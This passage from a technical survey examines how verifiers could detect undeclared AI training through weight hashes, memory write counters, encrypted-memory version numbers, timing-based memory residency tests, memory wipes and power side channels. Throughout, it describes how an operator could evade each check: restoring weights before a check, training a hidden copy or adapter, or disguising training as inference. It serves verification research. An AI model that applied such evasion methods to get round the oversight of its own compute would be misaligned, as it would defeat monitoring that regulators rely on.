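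Bit flips also matter to a verifier because they can change the weights on an honest server. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a discrete NVIDIA graphics card and used it to damage a model's weights. The card used GDDR6 memory, not HBM. According to *GPUThor* (2026), this attack and three later ones caused only tens of bit flips per memory bank, and the GPU's error-correcting code could stop them. *GPUThor* uses less regular access patterns to attack GPUs with error correction switched on. One recent defense, *SANAI* (2026), embeds error-correcting data in the weights themselves.

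A single flipped bit changes the root of a hash tree, as does a training step, but the verifier can then count the blocks that changed. If only one or two out of nearly two million changed, the cause is probably a fault or an attack, because ordinary training would have changed almost all of them.

### Rare writes and intact copies

An operator can reduce the number of weight writes by taking fewer optimizer steps, but this doesn't help it evade hash checks. If two hashes differ, the weights changed between the two checks, no matter how many times the chip rewrote them. Even if a run like Trinity's took only one optimizer step an hour, the hash would differ from the approved one after the first step.

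A check detects a change only if the changed weights are still on the chip. An operator could restore the approved weights after each period of training, so the checks should come at random times and without warning. If the chip spends a tenth of its time training, each check has a 10% chance of finding the wrong weights. By the same formula as for blocks, 44 checks give a 99% chance of detection. At an average of one check an hour, that takes less than two days. Training for only 1% of the time would extend this to 19 days, but the operator would need a hundred times as many chips to finish the run as quickly as it would by training full-time.

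Hashes are much less useful if the operator leaves the declared weights alone and trains another copy elsewhere in memory. The declared copy then passes every check, though it takes up memory that the training could otherwise use. In the running example, the weights, gradients and optimizer state for ordinary training with Adam need 128 GB. Adding the intact 16 GB copy brings the total to 144 GB, slightly more than the H200 has. But large runs divide the training data structures among many chips, and each chip's share could easily fit beside the declared model.

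With a LoRA adapter, the operator doesn't need a second copy, because the method uses the main weights without changing them. A rank-16 adapter, with its gradients and optimizer state, needs less than 1 GB. A matching hash therefore shows that the approved weights are in memory, but the chip could still be training something else. To rule that out, the verifier also has to check what is in the rest of the memory.

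## Monitors on the path between chip and memory

Hash checks can miss training if the operator restores the approved weights before the next check or trains another copy. A device that counted writes as they happened would record both the training and the restoration, and it could also monitor the rest of the memory. Current GPUs count some of their memory traffic, and several researchers have proposed new hardware that would monitor this traffic for a verifier.

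### What a memory controller sees

When a program changes a weight, the new value usually goes into the processor's cache first, and the cache passes it to the memory controller later. The controller receives an address, a direction (read or write) and the data. It can add up requests to total the bytes read and written, but it cannot identify those bytes as weights, activations or part of a climate model.

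The software's list of its tensors (blocks of numbers, such as the weights of one layer) would only partly help a monitor, because the list uses virtual addresses. The chip uses a page table to translate these into physical addresses before a request reaches the memory controller, and neighboring virtual pages can be far apart in physical memory. Chips also spread consecutive data over all their HBM stacks so that the stacks can work in parallel. The H200 has six stacks, so a monitor inside one would detect about 2.7 GB of a 16 GB rewrite.

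Byte counts include traffic that the programmer didn't request. In *How to compute dram__bytes_read.sum & dram__bytes_read.sum*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user multiplied a 32,768 × 2,048 matrix by a 2,048 × 32,768 matrix. The GPU's counters showed 2.43 GB of reads and 2.14 GB of writes. If the numbers had 16 bits each, the result takes up 2.15 GB, which is close to the measured writes. The two inputs take up only 0.27 GB, so the GPU apparently read them about nine times. The reply explains that the counters measure actual transfers, including repeated reads and data written back from the cache. The multiplication's read-write ratio was 1.1 to 1, almost the same as an optimizer step's, even though no optimizer was involved.

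### What current GPUs report

Data centers commonly monitor NVIDIA GPUs with Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines DCGM's memory reading as the fraction of cycles in which the memory sent or received data. A decode step and an optimizer step can therefore produce the same reading. DCGM reports bytes sent and received separately for the GPU's connections to the host and to other GPUs, but not for the GPU's own memory.

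Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for helping developers speed up their code, counts bytes read and bytes written separately. But according to a reply in another forum thread, *How to measure the number of HBM bytes read/written for a kernel?*, the tool shows these counts only when it profiles a kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU) or a chosen range of work, not when it samples periodically. NVIDIA's *Kernel Profiling Guide* suggests that collecting anything beyond basic data may require running the kernel again. That is fine for debugging but not for monitoring a data center around the clock.

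AMD's *System Speed-of-Light* also lists separate read and write rates for traffic between the L2 cache and the Infinity Fabric, which connects the cache to memory and other parts of the system.

| Tool | What it reports | Reads and writes separate? | How it collects the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA DCGM | share of cycles in which memory was busy | no | continuously, once a second by default and at most ten times a second, with low overhead |
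| NVIDIA Nsight Compute | bytes read and bytes written | yes | for one kernel or range at a time, possibly with repeated runs |
| AMD's profiler | bytes per second between the L2 cache and the fabric | yes | during a developer's profiling run |

None of these readings shows which addresses a program wrote to. The operator also controls them. DCGM, for example, needs administrator rights to read the counters and returns blank values while paused.

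According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), adapting an AI chip's existing counters is the cheapest way to meter it, but also the weakest against an adversary. NVIDIA's H100 already counts memory accesses, but its counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces.

### GPT-2 training, region by region

Training is easier to recognize when the data includes memory addresses. In *Beyond Hotness*, Ren and Peng (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on a 128-core ARM processor. They used a processor feature that samples roughly one in 1,024 operations and records the address each one accesses, and they kept only loads that missed the first-level cache.

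The three kinds of data had different access patterns. The addresses accessed in the weight region rose during the forward pass and fell during the backward pass. Accesses to activations and gradients were scattered in the forward pass and formed dense blocks in the backward pass. The program accessed the optimizer state only after the backward pass, and not at all during testing or text generation.

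Since Ren and Peng sampled only loads, their profile can't show when the optimizer rewrites the weights. But the order of the reads might be a sign of training. A chip serving a model reads the layers from first to last and then starts again with the first, while a training chip reads them from first to last and then in reverse. A chip that trains a LoRA adapter does this too, even though it never writes to the main weights. Ren and Peng did not test this, because they were looking for data that could move to slower memory. A GPU that processes several batches at once might also produce a less orderly pattern.

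A monitor at the memory would also have recorded less traffic than the profile did. The processor's caches handled nearly all the traffic to the activations and gradients, so hardly any reached the DRAM, but much larger models would overflow the caches.

Sampling one access in 1,024 should be enough to detect a complete rewrite of a model's weights. A full rewrite of the 8-billion-parameter example takes 500 million writes of 32 bytes, so a monitor that sampled writes at that rate would record about 490,000 of them. Writing a 5 MB rank-1 adapter would leave about 160 samples. Ren and Peng warn that a gap in the samples doesn't mean a region was idle, so sampling this sparse may not prove that nobody wrote to it. The ARM profiler slowed a test program by less than 0.6% when it used up to 10 GB of memory, and by 3.6% to 4.5% at 100 GB.

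### Monitors inside the memory stack

The DRAM in an HBM stack sits on a base layer that connects it to the processor. *Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing a "guarantee chiplet" with an open-source design beneath the stacks. It would observe memory traffic directly and sign statements about the work the processor has done. These could include snapshots of memory, records of the GPU's instructions, or the results of repeating a random sample of its calculations. Because several leading AI chips use the same HBM standard, one design could fit many of them. Its position under the memory would also make it hard to tamper with, and the verifier wouldn't have to trust the main processor.

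The chiplet could count or sample memory accesses, but there would be too many to log them all. Rambus has announced a controller for the coming HBM4E generation that moves 4.1 terabytes per second to each memory device (Cox, 2026, *Accelerate AI Workloads with Rambus HBM4E Memory Controller*). That is 128 billion 32-byte accesses per second, so a log with an 8-byte record for each would grow by about a terabyte per second.

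In *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) discuss a broader design in which a guarantee processor would check how the chip is used and a secure enclosure would protect it from tampering. The processor could certify that the operator has kept to the rules without revealing the code or data. HBM is one of several places they consider for this processor. They write that current HBM has little or no programmable computing ability, but that manufacturers are trying to add some to make AI chips more efficient. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* also discusses computing circuits under the memory, and a monitor could perhaps share that space.

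*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, Center for a New American Security, 2024) is sometimes cited for the same idea. Its design centers on a security module that keeps the chip from running unless its firmware, software and operating license are valid and up to date. Such a module could ensure that the chip runs approved monitoring firmware, but it doesn't count writes itself.

Other options would work with existing chips. NVIDIA allows devices from other companies to read HBM directly, so a verifier could plug one into a spare slot. The device could read the memory's contents but not monitor the traffic, so it could compare weights at two times but couldn't count the writes in between. Petrie and Aarne add that a sophisticated operator might fake the data on its way to the device, and that NVIDIA's confidential computing mode currently blocks this kind of access. A firmware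 update could give the verifier more information, because a small processor inside NVIDIA's GPUs has access to the memory controllers, but the chip accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

### A write counter for the declared weights

The simplest monitor for weight writes would store the start and end addresses of each declared weight region and add one to a counter whenever a write command's address falls inside a region. Loading the example model would bring the counter to 500 million, where it should stay as long as the server uses that model. One optimizer step would add another 500 million.

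The counters need very little circuitry. Ansari describes another of Petrie's proposals, for security blocks that each use fewer than 40,000 transistors. The H200's memory has 192 channels. If each channel's counter were as large as one of those blocks, the counters would together take 7.7 million transistors, or 0.01% of the chip's 80 billion. Checking addresses in parallel with the writes shouldn't slow the chip down.

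The verifier would have to trust the list of regions, the counter and the firmware that reports the result. The operator must also be unable to reset the counter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists counters that can only go up among the components such systems would need. A firmware update might let existing GPUs report a running total of all writes, but counting the writes to one region probably requires new circuits.

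The old region shows no writes if the software puts updated weights at a new address or the operator trains a second copy elsewhere. The monitor could instead count writes across all of memory. Dividing the H200's 141 GB into 8 MiB blocks, the size Ren and Peng used for their plots, would take about 16,800 counters, or 134 kilobytes at 8 bytes each. The verifier would then see every region the chip rewrites, but would have to work out which ones hold weights. Activation buffers would show far more writes than anything else, because the chip reuses them constantly.

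### Read-only weights and modified pages

A page table contains permissions as well as addresses. If software marks a page as read-only, the chip blocks writes to it and reports a fault. NVIDIA's GPUs have a read-only flag. A server could load an approved model, mark the model's pages as read-only and notify the verifier whenever it removes the protection.

Reads would be no slower, because the chip looks up the page table anyway. But the operator's own software normally sets the permissions, so the verifier would need trusted firmware to control them. The verifier would also have to make sure that no second entry in the page table allows writes to the same physical memory. Network cards and other devices that write directly to memory may use a different page table. A lock in the memory controller would cover all of these routes, but would need new hardware.

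Locking the weights as read-only suits a server that swaps models every few hours. DeepSeek's servers, which move experts about every ten minutes, would have to unlock part of their weights each time. A server that copies its weights from the host at every decode step couldn't use the lock. The lock also doesn't prevent training in the rest of the memory.

If blocking writes is impractical, the chip could record which pages have changed. CPUs do this with a "dirty bit" in each page table entry, which the processor sets when a program writes to the page. The example's weights fill about 7,600 pages of 2 MiB each, so a record with one bit per page would take less than a kilobyte. Each bit would show whether its page has changed since the bit was last cleared, but not how many times.

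Current GPUs lack this feature. PhoenixOS (Wei et al., 2025), a system that saves the state of a GPU program while it keeps running, uses software to find out which data changed during the save. It predicts what each kernel will write from the kernel's arguments, and checks the prediction with code inserted into the kernel. A verifier could do the same only if it trusted the software that launches the kernels.

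### Version numbers in encrypted memory

Some processors encrypt their memory to protect it from people with physical access to the machine. Encryption alone doesn't prevent an attacker from copying an encrypted value and putting it back after the memory has changed. *Toleo* (Dong, Rosenblum and Narayanasamy, 2024) explains that trusted hardware prevents this by keeping a version number for each cache block, the small unit in which a processor moves data. A hash tree protects the version numbers.

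In a common form of this encryption, the chip uses its secret key, the block's address and the version number to generate a string of random-looking bits, then mixes that string with the data. It must never use the same string for two different values, so it raises the version number at every write but not at reads. The version number therefore counts the writes to each block, which is the record a verifier would want. A block of weights might have version 1 after loading, still have version 1 after a million decode steps, and reach version 101 after 100 optimizer steps.

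The version numbers take up space and bandwidth. An 8-byte version number for each 64-byte block would take up an eighth as much memory as the data. Dong and colleagues write that existing systems protect only a few megabytes because looking up the hash tree causes too many extra memory accesses.

Two accelerator designs reduce the overhead. Common Counters (Na and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that GPU programs often write to all blocks in a large region equally often, so the blocks can share one number. A shared number would be convenient for a verifier, since ordinary training rewrites all the weights at every step. MGX (Hua and colleagues, 2022) doesn't store the numbers in memory. The accelerator derives them from what the program is doing, such as which layer it has reached. This lowered the slowdown for neural networks from 28% to 4%, but it leaves no stored record of each block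 for the verifier to read.

The verifier would have to trust the encryption circuits and know when the chip has restarted, because the chip may then start over with a new key and new version numbers. Existing GPUs would not help much. Even in confidential computing mode, NVIDIA's H100 doesn't encrypt its HBM, so it has no version numbers.

The next table compares the three designs for the 8-billion-parameter example. It assumes that the version numbers cover the whole memory.

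| Activity | Counter for the declared weights | Read-only weights | Version numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill and decode | no change | no fault | rise only outside the weights |
| Optimizer step on the declared weights | rises by 500 million | fault | rise by 1 throughout the weights |
| Swapping in another approved model | rises by 500 million | operator must unlock the pages | rise by 1 throughout the weights |
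| Training, then restoring the approved weights | rises at every step and at the restoration | fault at the first step | rise at every step and at the restoration |
| Training a second copy | no change | no fault | rise by 1 per step in another large region |
| Training a LoRA adapter | no change | no fault | rise in a few megabytes that may be hard to find |

All three designs are better than hash checks at catching an operator who restores the approved weights. Only the version numbers, or a counter for every region, would give any sign of a second copy. Like hash checks, they would not show whether the new weights came from an optimizer or a file.

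### Lead times and mutual trust

New hardware takes years to become common. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a guarantee processor to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for developing the most advanced models. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work, or between about September 2030 and late 2034 if work started at the end of 2026. CNAS estimates 18 months to four years for development, and Ansari cites a further four years for wide deployment. The CNAS estimate is not independent of Petrie and Aarne's, since Aarne contributed to both.

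Even that may be optimistic for a strict agreement. A chip too old for the most advanced models can still train smaller ones, and 32 H100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. A verifier would have to monitor the older chips in some other way or have them removed.

The long lead time is also a reason to start early. CNAS points out that governments could leave the mechanisms unused until they need them. Few companies would have to cooperate, since only three produce HBM at a globally competitive scale, according to Freed, Pilz and colleagues (2026) in *High Bandwidth Memory*. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), another part of the flexHEG series, recommends saving time by starting from existing technology and designs that operators can add to current chips and servers.

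Trust between rival states may be harder to achieve, because a chiplet that watches all memory traffic could also spy on it. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (2021) describes this kind of danger in processors assembled from several chiplets, where a malicious chiplet can passively learn which addresses the others write to from the messages that keep their caches consistent. An operator would worry about such a backdoor, and the verifier about a hidden flaw that lets the operator falsify the counts. Petrie and Aarne accept that a state which helps design the hardware could plant subtle weaknesses that might be very hard to rule out.

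They suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips, or installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and having them vote. They argue that the system doesn't have to be perfect, as long as cheating isn't worthwhile. Random inspections would help, because an operator would have to tamper with many chips to hide a large training run.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, are less confident. They cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Flaws in a chip's design or manufacture can't be patched once the chip is in use. Cankaya and colleagues would instead record hashes of all data that enters or leaves a data center. Passive splitters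 in the optical cables would let each side check the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust the other's processors. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But the device would not record traffic between a chip and its memory. It is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, and doesn't directly prevent the work.

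## Testing what a chip's memory holds

Hashes and write counters for the approved weights can miss training that uses a second copy or an adapter elsewhere in memory, so a verifier also has to account for the rest of the memory.

### A memory budget

Serving takes much less memory than training. In the running example, the weights and the KV cache for 64 users take up about 33 GB of the H200's 141 GB, while training with Adam takes 128 GB plus activations.

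In a comment on Clymer's post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a reader suggested using this difference, arguing that a GPU that has to keep the registered weights in its memory has no space left for the intermediate values of training. In the single-chip example, this is true by only 3 GB, and a small saving would remove that margin. Storing the optimizer's running averages in 8 bits instead of 32 would shrink the training state from 16 to 10 bytes per parameter, which is 80 GB in total.

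Dividing the training state among several chips frees up even more space:

| Training method | Training state per chip | Space left beside the 16 GB approved copy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, one chip | 128 GB | none |
| All weights, one chip, 8-bit averages | 80 GB | 45 GB |
| All weights, divided among 8 chips | 16 GB | 109 GB |
| All weights, divided among 64 chips | 2 GB | 123 GB |
| Rank-16 adapter, one chip | 0.7 GB | 124 GB |

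The remaining space also has to hold activations and layers temporarily fetched from other chips. But when the training state is split across 64 chips, each chip's share is no bigger than the KV cache of eight users. To detect it, the verifier would have to account for almost every gigabyte of the chip's memory.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar argument about computing time, in which the operator tries to show that too few unverified operations remain for a violation. But chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so they perform more operations than the work requires, and an operator could hide other work in the difference. Memory has similar slack, because a server reserves space for KV entries that it may not need yet. According to the paper, limits on the connections between chips avoid the problem of repeated calculations.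 They would also help with the memory budget, because an operator could no longer spread the training state thinly over many chips.

### Timing a hash over a known block

A verifier could also fill the unexplained space with its own data. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. Their test works as follows:

1. The verifier places a large block of random data in the GPU's HBM. Random data can't be compressed, so the block takes up its full size.
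2. After a random wait of up to two minutes, the verifier sends the GPU a set of new random numbers.
3. The GPU computes a hash from these numbers and the block. It uses Argon2id, a hash function designed to need a lot of memory. Each result determines where the function reads next, so the GPU can't fetch the right data in advance.
4. The GPU combines its results into one short hash and sends it back.
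5. The verifier checks that the hash is correct and arrived on time, then picks a new waiting time.

If the operator has moved the block to the host computer's memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch the data over a much slower connection. The extra delay is roughly

ΔT = S / B

where S is the amount of data the GPU has to fetch and B is the bandwidth of the connection.

Monfared and colleagues measured how long an NVIDIA H100 took to answer challenges about a 60 GB block. The GPU took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the host's memory than when it was in HBM, and the two sets of times were easy to tell apart. They could still be told apart when the challenges came over a network, and when the GPU accessed the block beforehand to speed up its answer.

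Fetching all 60 GB from the host would take at least about a second, which suggests that each challenge reads only part of the block. The delay should shrink if less of the block is missing. If it shrinks in proportion, moving 2 GB off the chip would add only about 12 milliseconds, which might be hard to distinguish from normal variation. The freed 2 GB would be enough to hold one chip's share of the training state in the 64-chip example.

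### Trust, cost and interference

The test is meant for a verifier who trusts neither the host computer nor the GPU. Monfared and colleagues also describe three easier settings, in which the host has a secure enclave, both devices use NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, or the verifier trusts the host but not the GPU. They focus on the hardest setting because an operator can forge the GPU's counters and researchers have repeatedly broken secure enclaves.

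The verifier also needs to know which device is answering. Different GPU models round numbers in slightly different ways, and Monfared and colleagues propose using this as a fingerprint. The fingerprint identifies the GPU model but not the individual chip, so another H100 could answer in place of the one being tested. They consider this acceptable, but a data center may have thousands of identical chips. Challenging all of them at once would help, because an H100 has 80 GB of memory and can't hold another chip's 60 GB block as well as its own.

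In a ten-minute trial with language models running, the test used negligible extra power and hardly slowed text generation. To measure how much computing capacity is free, Monfared and colleagues also tried three kinds of computing puzzle that keep the GPU constantly busy. All three used noticeably more power.

The main drawback of the residency test is that it takes up memory. If a verifier filled the 108 GB that the example server doesn't use, the operator would lose space for the KV caches of about 410 more users. The verifier would also have to shrink the block whenever demand rose.

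Monfared and colleagues also ran the test alongside language models of different sizes. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, needed more memory than the GPU had, so part of the block moved to the host's memory and the answers took visibly longer. An operator can pass the test by keeping the block in HBM, but the model then has less memory and runs more slowly.

The researchers describe their measurements as "heuristic indicators" rather than proofs. They did not set a threshold for a suspicious delay or measure how often the test would miss a violation or raise a false alarm. A clear delay shows only that something displaced the block, and serving a model to customers would displace it just as training would. A fast answer gives no information about the 20 GB outside the block, which could hold one chip's share of the training state in the eight-chip example.

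To check whether stored data came from training, a verifier needs a record of how the data changed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines a system in which the processor declares in real time how it will update each block of memory. The verifier reads parts of the HBM directly and repeats a sample of the calculations. The proposal estimates that one component, software to translate GPU programs into a standard description, would take about four person-years to develop. It leaves open how far a verifier could trust data read from HBM over the connection to the host.

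### Memory pinging

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) proposes similar challenges as an optional addition to network taps. In a memory challenge, or ping, the verifier asks for data that the operator claims to hold, then times the answer. The verifier could ask for random parts of the approved weights to confirm that they are present, or fill all the memory with random data to confirm that no space is left.

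The time limit has to rule out copies kept elsewhere, and Cankaya gives these approximate retrieval times:

| Where the data is | Time to retrieve it |
|---|---|
| Memory of the same server | 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds |
| Memory of another server, over a fast network | 1 to 2 microseconds |
| A very fast data center SSD | 3 to 6 microseconds |

With carefully tuned software, the response time should vary randomly by about a tenth of a microsecond, or a few tenths at most. A probe at the server's network port could then distinguish the server's own memory from a neighbor's. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has demonstrated this.

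Some chips are so closely connected that a probe couldn't tell their memories apart. Cankaya calls such a group a response-time domain. The verifier would have to treat the group as one large memory and account for all of it at once. Cankaya estimates that one probe per group would probably cost far less than the chips, but that one per server would be expensive. Network taps are the main method in Cankaya's design partly because they don't have to be so close to the memory.

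### Proof of memory

Filling memory with random data wastes space that honest servers could use. Clymer's post describes a way to count the servers' real work instead. The verifier records the traffic to and from the servers and repeats a random sample of the requests with the declared model. Repeating them checks that the declared model produced the answers and shows how much memory or computing time the requests needed. The verifier then compares the total with what the servers have available. Clymer calls this "proof of memory" or "proof of work", depending on which resource the verifier measures.

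Clymer wants the declared work to account for more than 95% of the computation. Clymer chose this figure because an operator might be able to hide about 5% of its chips in secret data centers anyway, so a similar amount of spare capacity on the monitored servers would make little difference.

If the verifier applied the same percentage to memory, the operator would have to account for 134 of the example server's 141 GB. The weights take up 16 GB, so the KV cache would need to hold about 900,000 tokens, or 2,000 tokens for each of 450 users. With 64 users, the declared work accounts for only 23% of the memory. An operator would have to keep its servers' memory nearly full or let the verifier fill the rest with random data.

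The remaining 7 GB is enough for some kinds of training. Nineteen such chips could together hold the full training state of the 8-billion-parameter model, with little space left for activations. A nearly full memory also doesn't show how the chip spends its time. The chip could hold 134 GB of approved data and use most of its computing power to train a small adapter in the other 7 GB. A verifier who wants to limit the amount of training would therefore have to account for computing time as well as memory.

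### Wiping the memory

A verifier could also erase the memory periodically so that training can't make lasting progress. In Clymer's description, each server fills its memory with random-looking data that takes some effort to compute. The verifier asks for randomly chosen parts and checks them. If the answers are correct and fast enough, the server must have stored the data and overwritten its previous contents. The operator then reloads an approved model over a fast connection.

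Between wipes, the verifier would limit all other traffic to each server rack, for example to 100 kilobytes per second. The limit would make it hard to use the servers for rollouts in reinforcement learning, which need new weights after every update. Sending 3 GB of weights at that speed would take over eight hours, so Clymer proposes a wipe every few minutes.

A wipe has to cover almost all of the memory. Clymer considers a rack with 100 GPUs of 192 GB each, or 19,200 GB in total. A small model of 1 GB would take up only 0.005% of that. The calculation gives different results for the models in the running example:

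| Data that should not survive | Size | Share of memory the wipe must cover |
|---|---|---|
| The example model's weights | 16 GB | 99.92% |
| Clymer's small model | 1 GB | 99.995% |
| A rank-16 adapter | 84 MB | 99.9996% |

Clymer's general requirement is that a test cover over 99.99% of a chip's memory. Ordinary diagnostic software covers far less. NVIDIA's *GPU Memory Plugin*, which looks for faulty memory by writing test patterns and reading them back, uses 75% of a GPU's memory by default. On an H200, that would leave 35 GB untested.

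### Amodo Design's test

In *Memory Wipes*, the hardware firm Amodo Design reports testing memory wipes on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, and then on a server with H200 GPUs. Sending enough random data to fill the 500 terabytes of memory and storage in a rack would take two to three hours over an ordinary data center link, so the engineers had the server generate the data itself.

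They used a method for small internet-connected devices from *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024). According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), all software-based protocols up to 2019 assumed that the device could communicate only with the verifier during the test. Bursuc and colleagues assume only that any outside helper is too far away to answer in time.

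The verifier sends a short random number, the seed, from which the server computes a long series of labels. Each label is a hash of its own position and several earlier labels:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

Here H is the hash function and p₁ to pₖ are the positions of the earlier labels. If the server discards a label, it has to recompute that label from others, which may also be missing. The server stores only labels that would take many steps to recompute, because it could discard the easy ones and recompute them when asked.

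The verifier therefore needs to know how many hashes a cheating server could compute before the time limit. Amodo Design's processor computed 40.9 million hashes per second, and the engineers set the limit at one millisecond:

40.9 million × 0.001 = 40,900 hashes

They arranged the labels so that replacing a missing one would take at least 65,536 hashes, too many to finish in time.

To meet this security requirement while filling 130 GiB with labels in one large structure, the server would have to compute about 2,000 times as many labels as it could store, which would take 61 hours. The engineers reduced the time by dividing the memory into smaller sections and using the GPUs for the HBM. From their measurements, they estimated that wiping the memory of a GB200 compute tray, a server with four GPUs, would take 43 minutes. This estimate comes from a corrected analysis, because an earlier version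 of the post left out part of the security requirement.

Disks are much slower. The engineers filled a 1-terabyte SSD with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes per second. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 GiB and averaged 160 MiB per second over the whole disk. At that rate, wiping the 15 terabytes of disk space in a GB200 tray could take over 24 hours. Writing to several disks in parallel might be faster, and Amodo Design is also considering data centers that keep disks separate from the trays.

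Even without disks, a wipe would take 43 minutes, much too long to repeat every few minutes. A daily wipe would take up 3% of the server's time, but in a day the operator could send 8.6 GB to the rack at 100 kilobytes per second.

The one-millisecond limit also allows plenty of time to fetch data from a neighboring server, which takes only a microsecond or two. So the verifier would have to disconnect the servers from each other or wipe them all at once. Otherwise, Amodo Design notes, the operator could move data elsewhere while the verifier wipes each part.

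Memory wipes are also part of the verification plan for *AI 2040*, in which the AI Futures Project recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Fides*, an open-source software project based on the plan, Amodo Design graded most of the engineering work as active, not started or not on track in a status report, but graded memory wipes as "uncertain".

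### Memory that a wipe cannot reach

A server can't erase all of its memory while running, because it needs an operating system and drivers to carry out the wipe. On the Raspberry Pi, Amodo Design erased over 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory, or about 95%. The engineers think a minimal version of Linux could leave less than 1 GiB unerased.

If that figure applies to each GB200 tray, which has about 1.7 terabytes of memory, not counting its disks, the wipe would cover roughly 99.94%, less than Clymer's requirement. The 18 trays in a rack would have up to 19 GB unwiped in total. The operating system and drivers would use some of that space, but the total is larger than the example model.

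The verifier may not know about all the memory. Clymer doubted that wipes could be thorough enough, partly because of memory that only the firmware can access, and rated them "maybe impractical" given a year of preparation. SSDs contain spare storage that the host computer normally can't address, and Cankaya lists leftover flash capacity as an open problem. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo Design hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it.

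Small amounts of hidden memory matter much less for proof of memory, because a 95% requirement already leaves 7 GB per chip unexplained in the running example. Clymer originally called proof of work and proof of memory "probably practical", but said they had many snags and had not been robustly demonstrated. In a later edit to the post, Clymer was more optimistic about developing all these measures at short notice, and called proof of memory and repeating sampled outputs "probably workable".

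## Power and telemetry experiments that look for the optimizer step

Hash checks, write counters and memory tests rely on hardware or software inside the operator's servers. A verifier could instead clamp a current probe around a chip's power cable and read it without the operator's help. The probe can't count memory writes, but the current changes during the optimizer step because that step loads the chip very differently from the rest of training. Experiments in 2026 looked for this and other signs of training in the supply current of a single GPU, in NVIDIA GPUs' built-in telemetry, and in simulated power data for a whole data center.

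### Why the optimizer step shows

The forward and backward passes consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. The optimizer step needs far less arithmetic, roughly a dozen operations per weight according to *FORGE*, or about 100 billion for the 8-billion-parameter example. An H200 can do that much arithmetic in a millisecond or two, but it needs at least 47 milliseconds to move the 224 GB of data. The arithmetic units therefore spend most of the step waiting for memory, and the chip should draw less power.

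Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded an H200's current and found that the optimizer step was the clearest sign of training. The optimizer step is quieter than the forward and backward passes, and more of its signal lies at low frequencies.

The probe, a Rogowski coil, picks up the magnetic field around the power cables. It responds only to changes in the current faster than 34 cycles per second. A dip in its signal therefore means that the current is fluctuating less. In this experiment the chip is probably also drawing less power at those moments, but the probe does not measure power.

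### Recordings from one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp attached the probe to a single H200 NVL, the plug-in card version of the chip. They measured the current 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 ordinary recordings include runs of 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters.

| Work | Recordings |
|---|---|
| Inference | 170 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 170 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 170 |
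| Fine-tuning with gradient accumulation | 170 |
| 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU | 250 |

They reduced each recording to 30 numbers, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band and how regularly the signal rises and falls. None of these depends on the signal's overall strength. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classified each recording as training, inference or not AI work. It classified 97% of recordings correctly in tests on AI models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time.

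The fast sampling was unnecessary. Accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 as many samples, or about 38,000 per second. Almost all of the useful signal lies below 20 kHz.

Gradient accumulation did not hide training from the detector, which recognized 94–100% of ordinary training recordings across all three kinds of fine-tuning combined. But this was a mild test, because most models processed only four micro-batches per optimizer step, and Gargiulo and Kulp chose that number so that every recording contained at least one complete step. Trinity's steps were about 20 seconds apart and Neurograf's about 42, so most five-second recordings of those runs would contain no step. A detector would then have to recognize training from the forward and backward passes alone, or the verifier would have to record for longer.

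### Four disguises and their cost

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings in which they disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested two detectors on each disguise, one trained only on the ordinary recordings and one also trained on the other three disguises.

| Disguise | Detected by the first detector | Detected by the second detector | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
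| Splitting up the optimizer step | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the training down | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA training with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| The same, with an added detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

The detection ranges are 95% intervals that reflect differences among the 17 models. The last column covers the four models with published figures and compares each disguise with ordinary fine-tuning of all weights. An operator who loses 28–69% of the speed needs 1.4 to 3.2 times as many chips to train on the same amount of data in the same time. For LoRA, the comparison understates how much the disguise slows training, because undisguised LoRA is usually much faster than ordinary fine-tuning.

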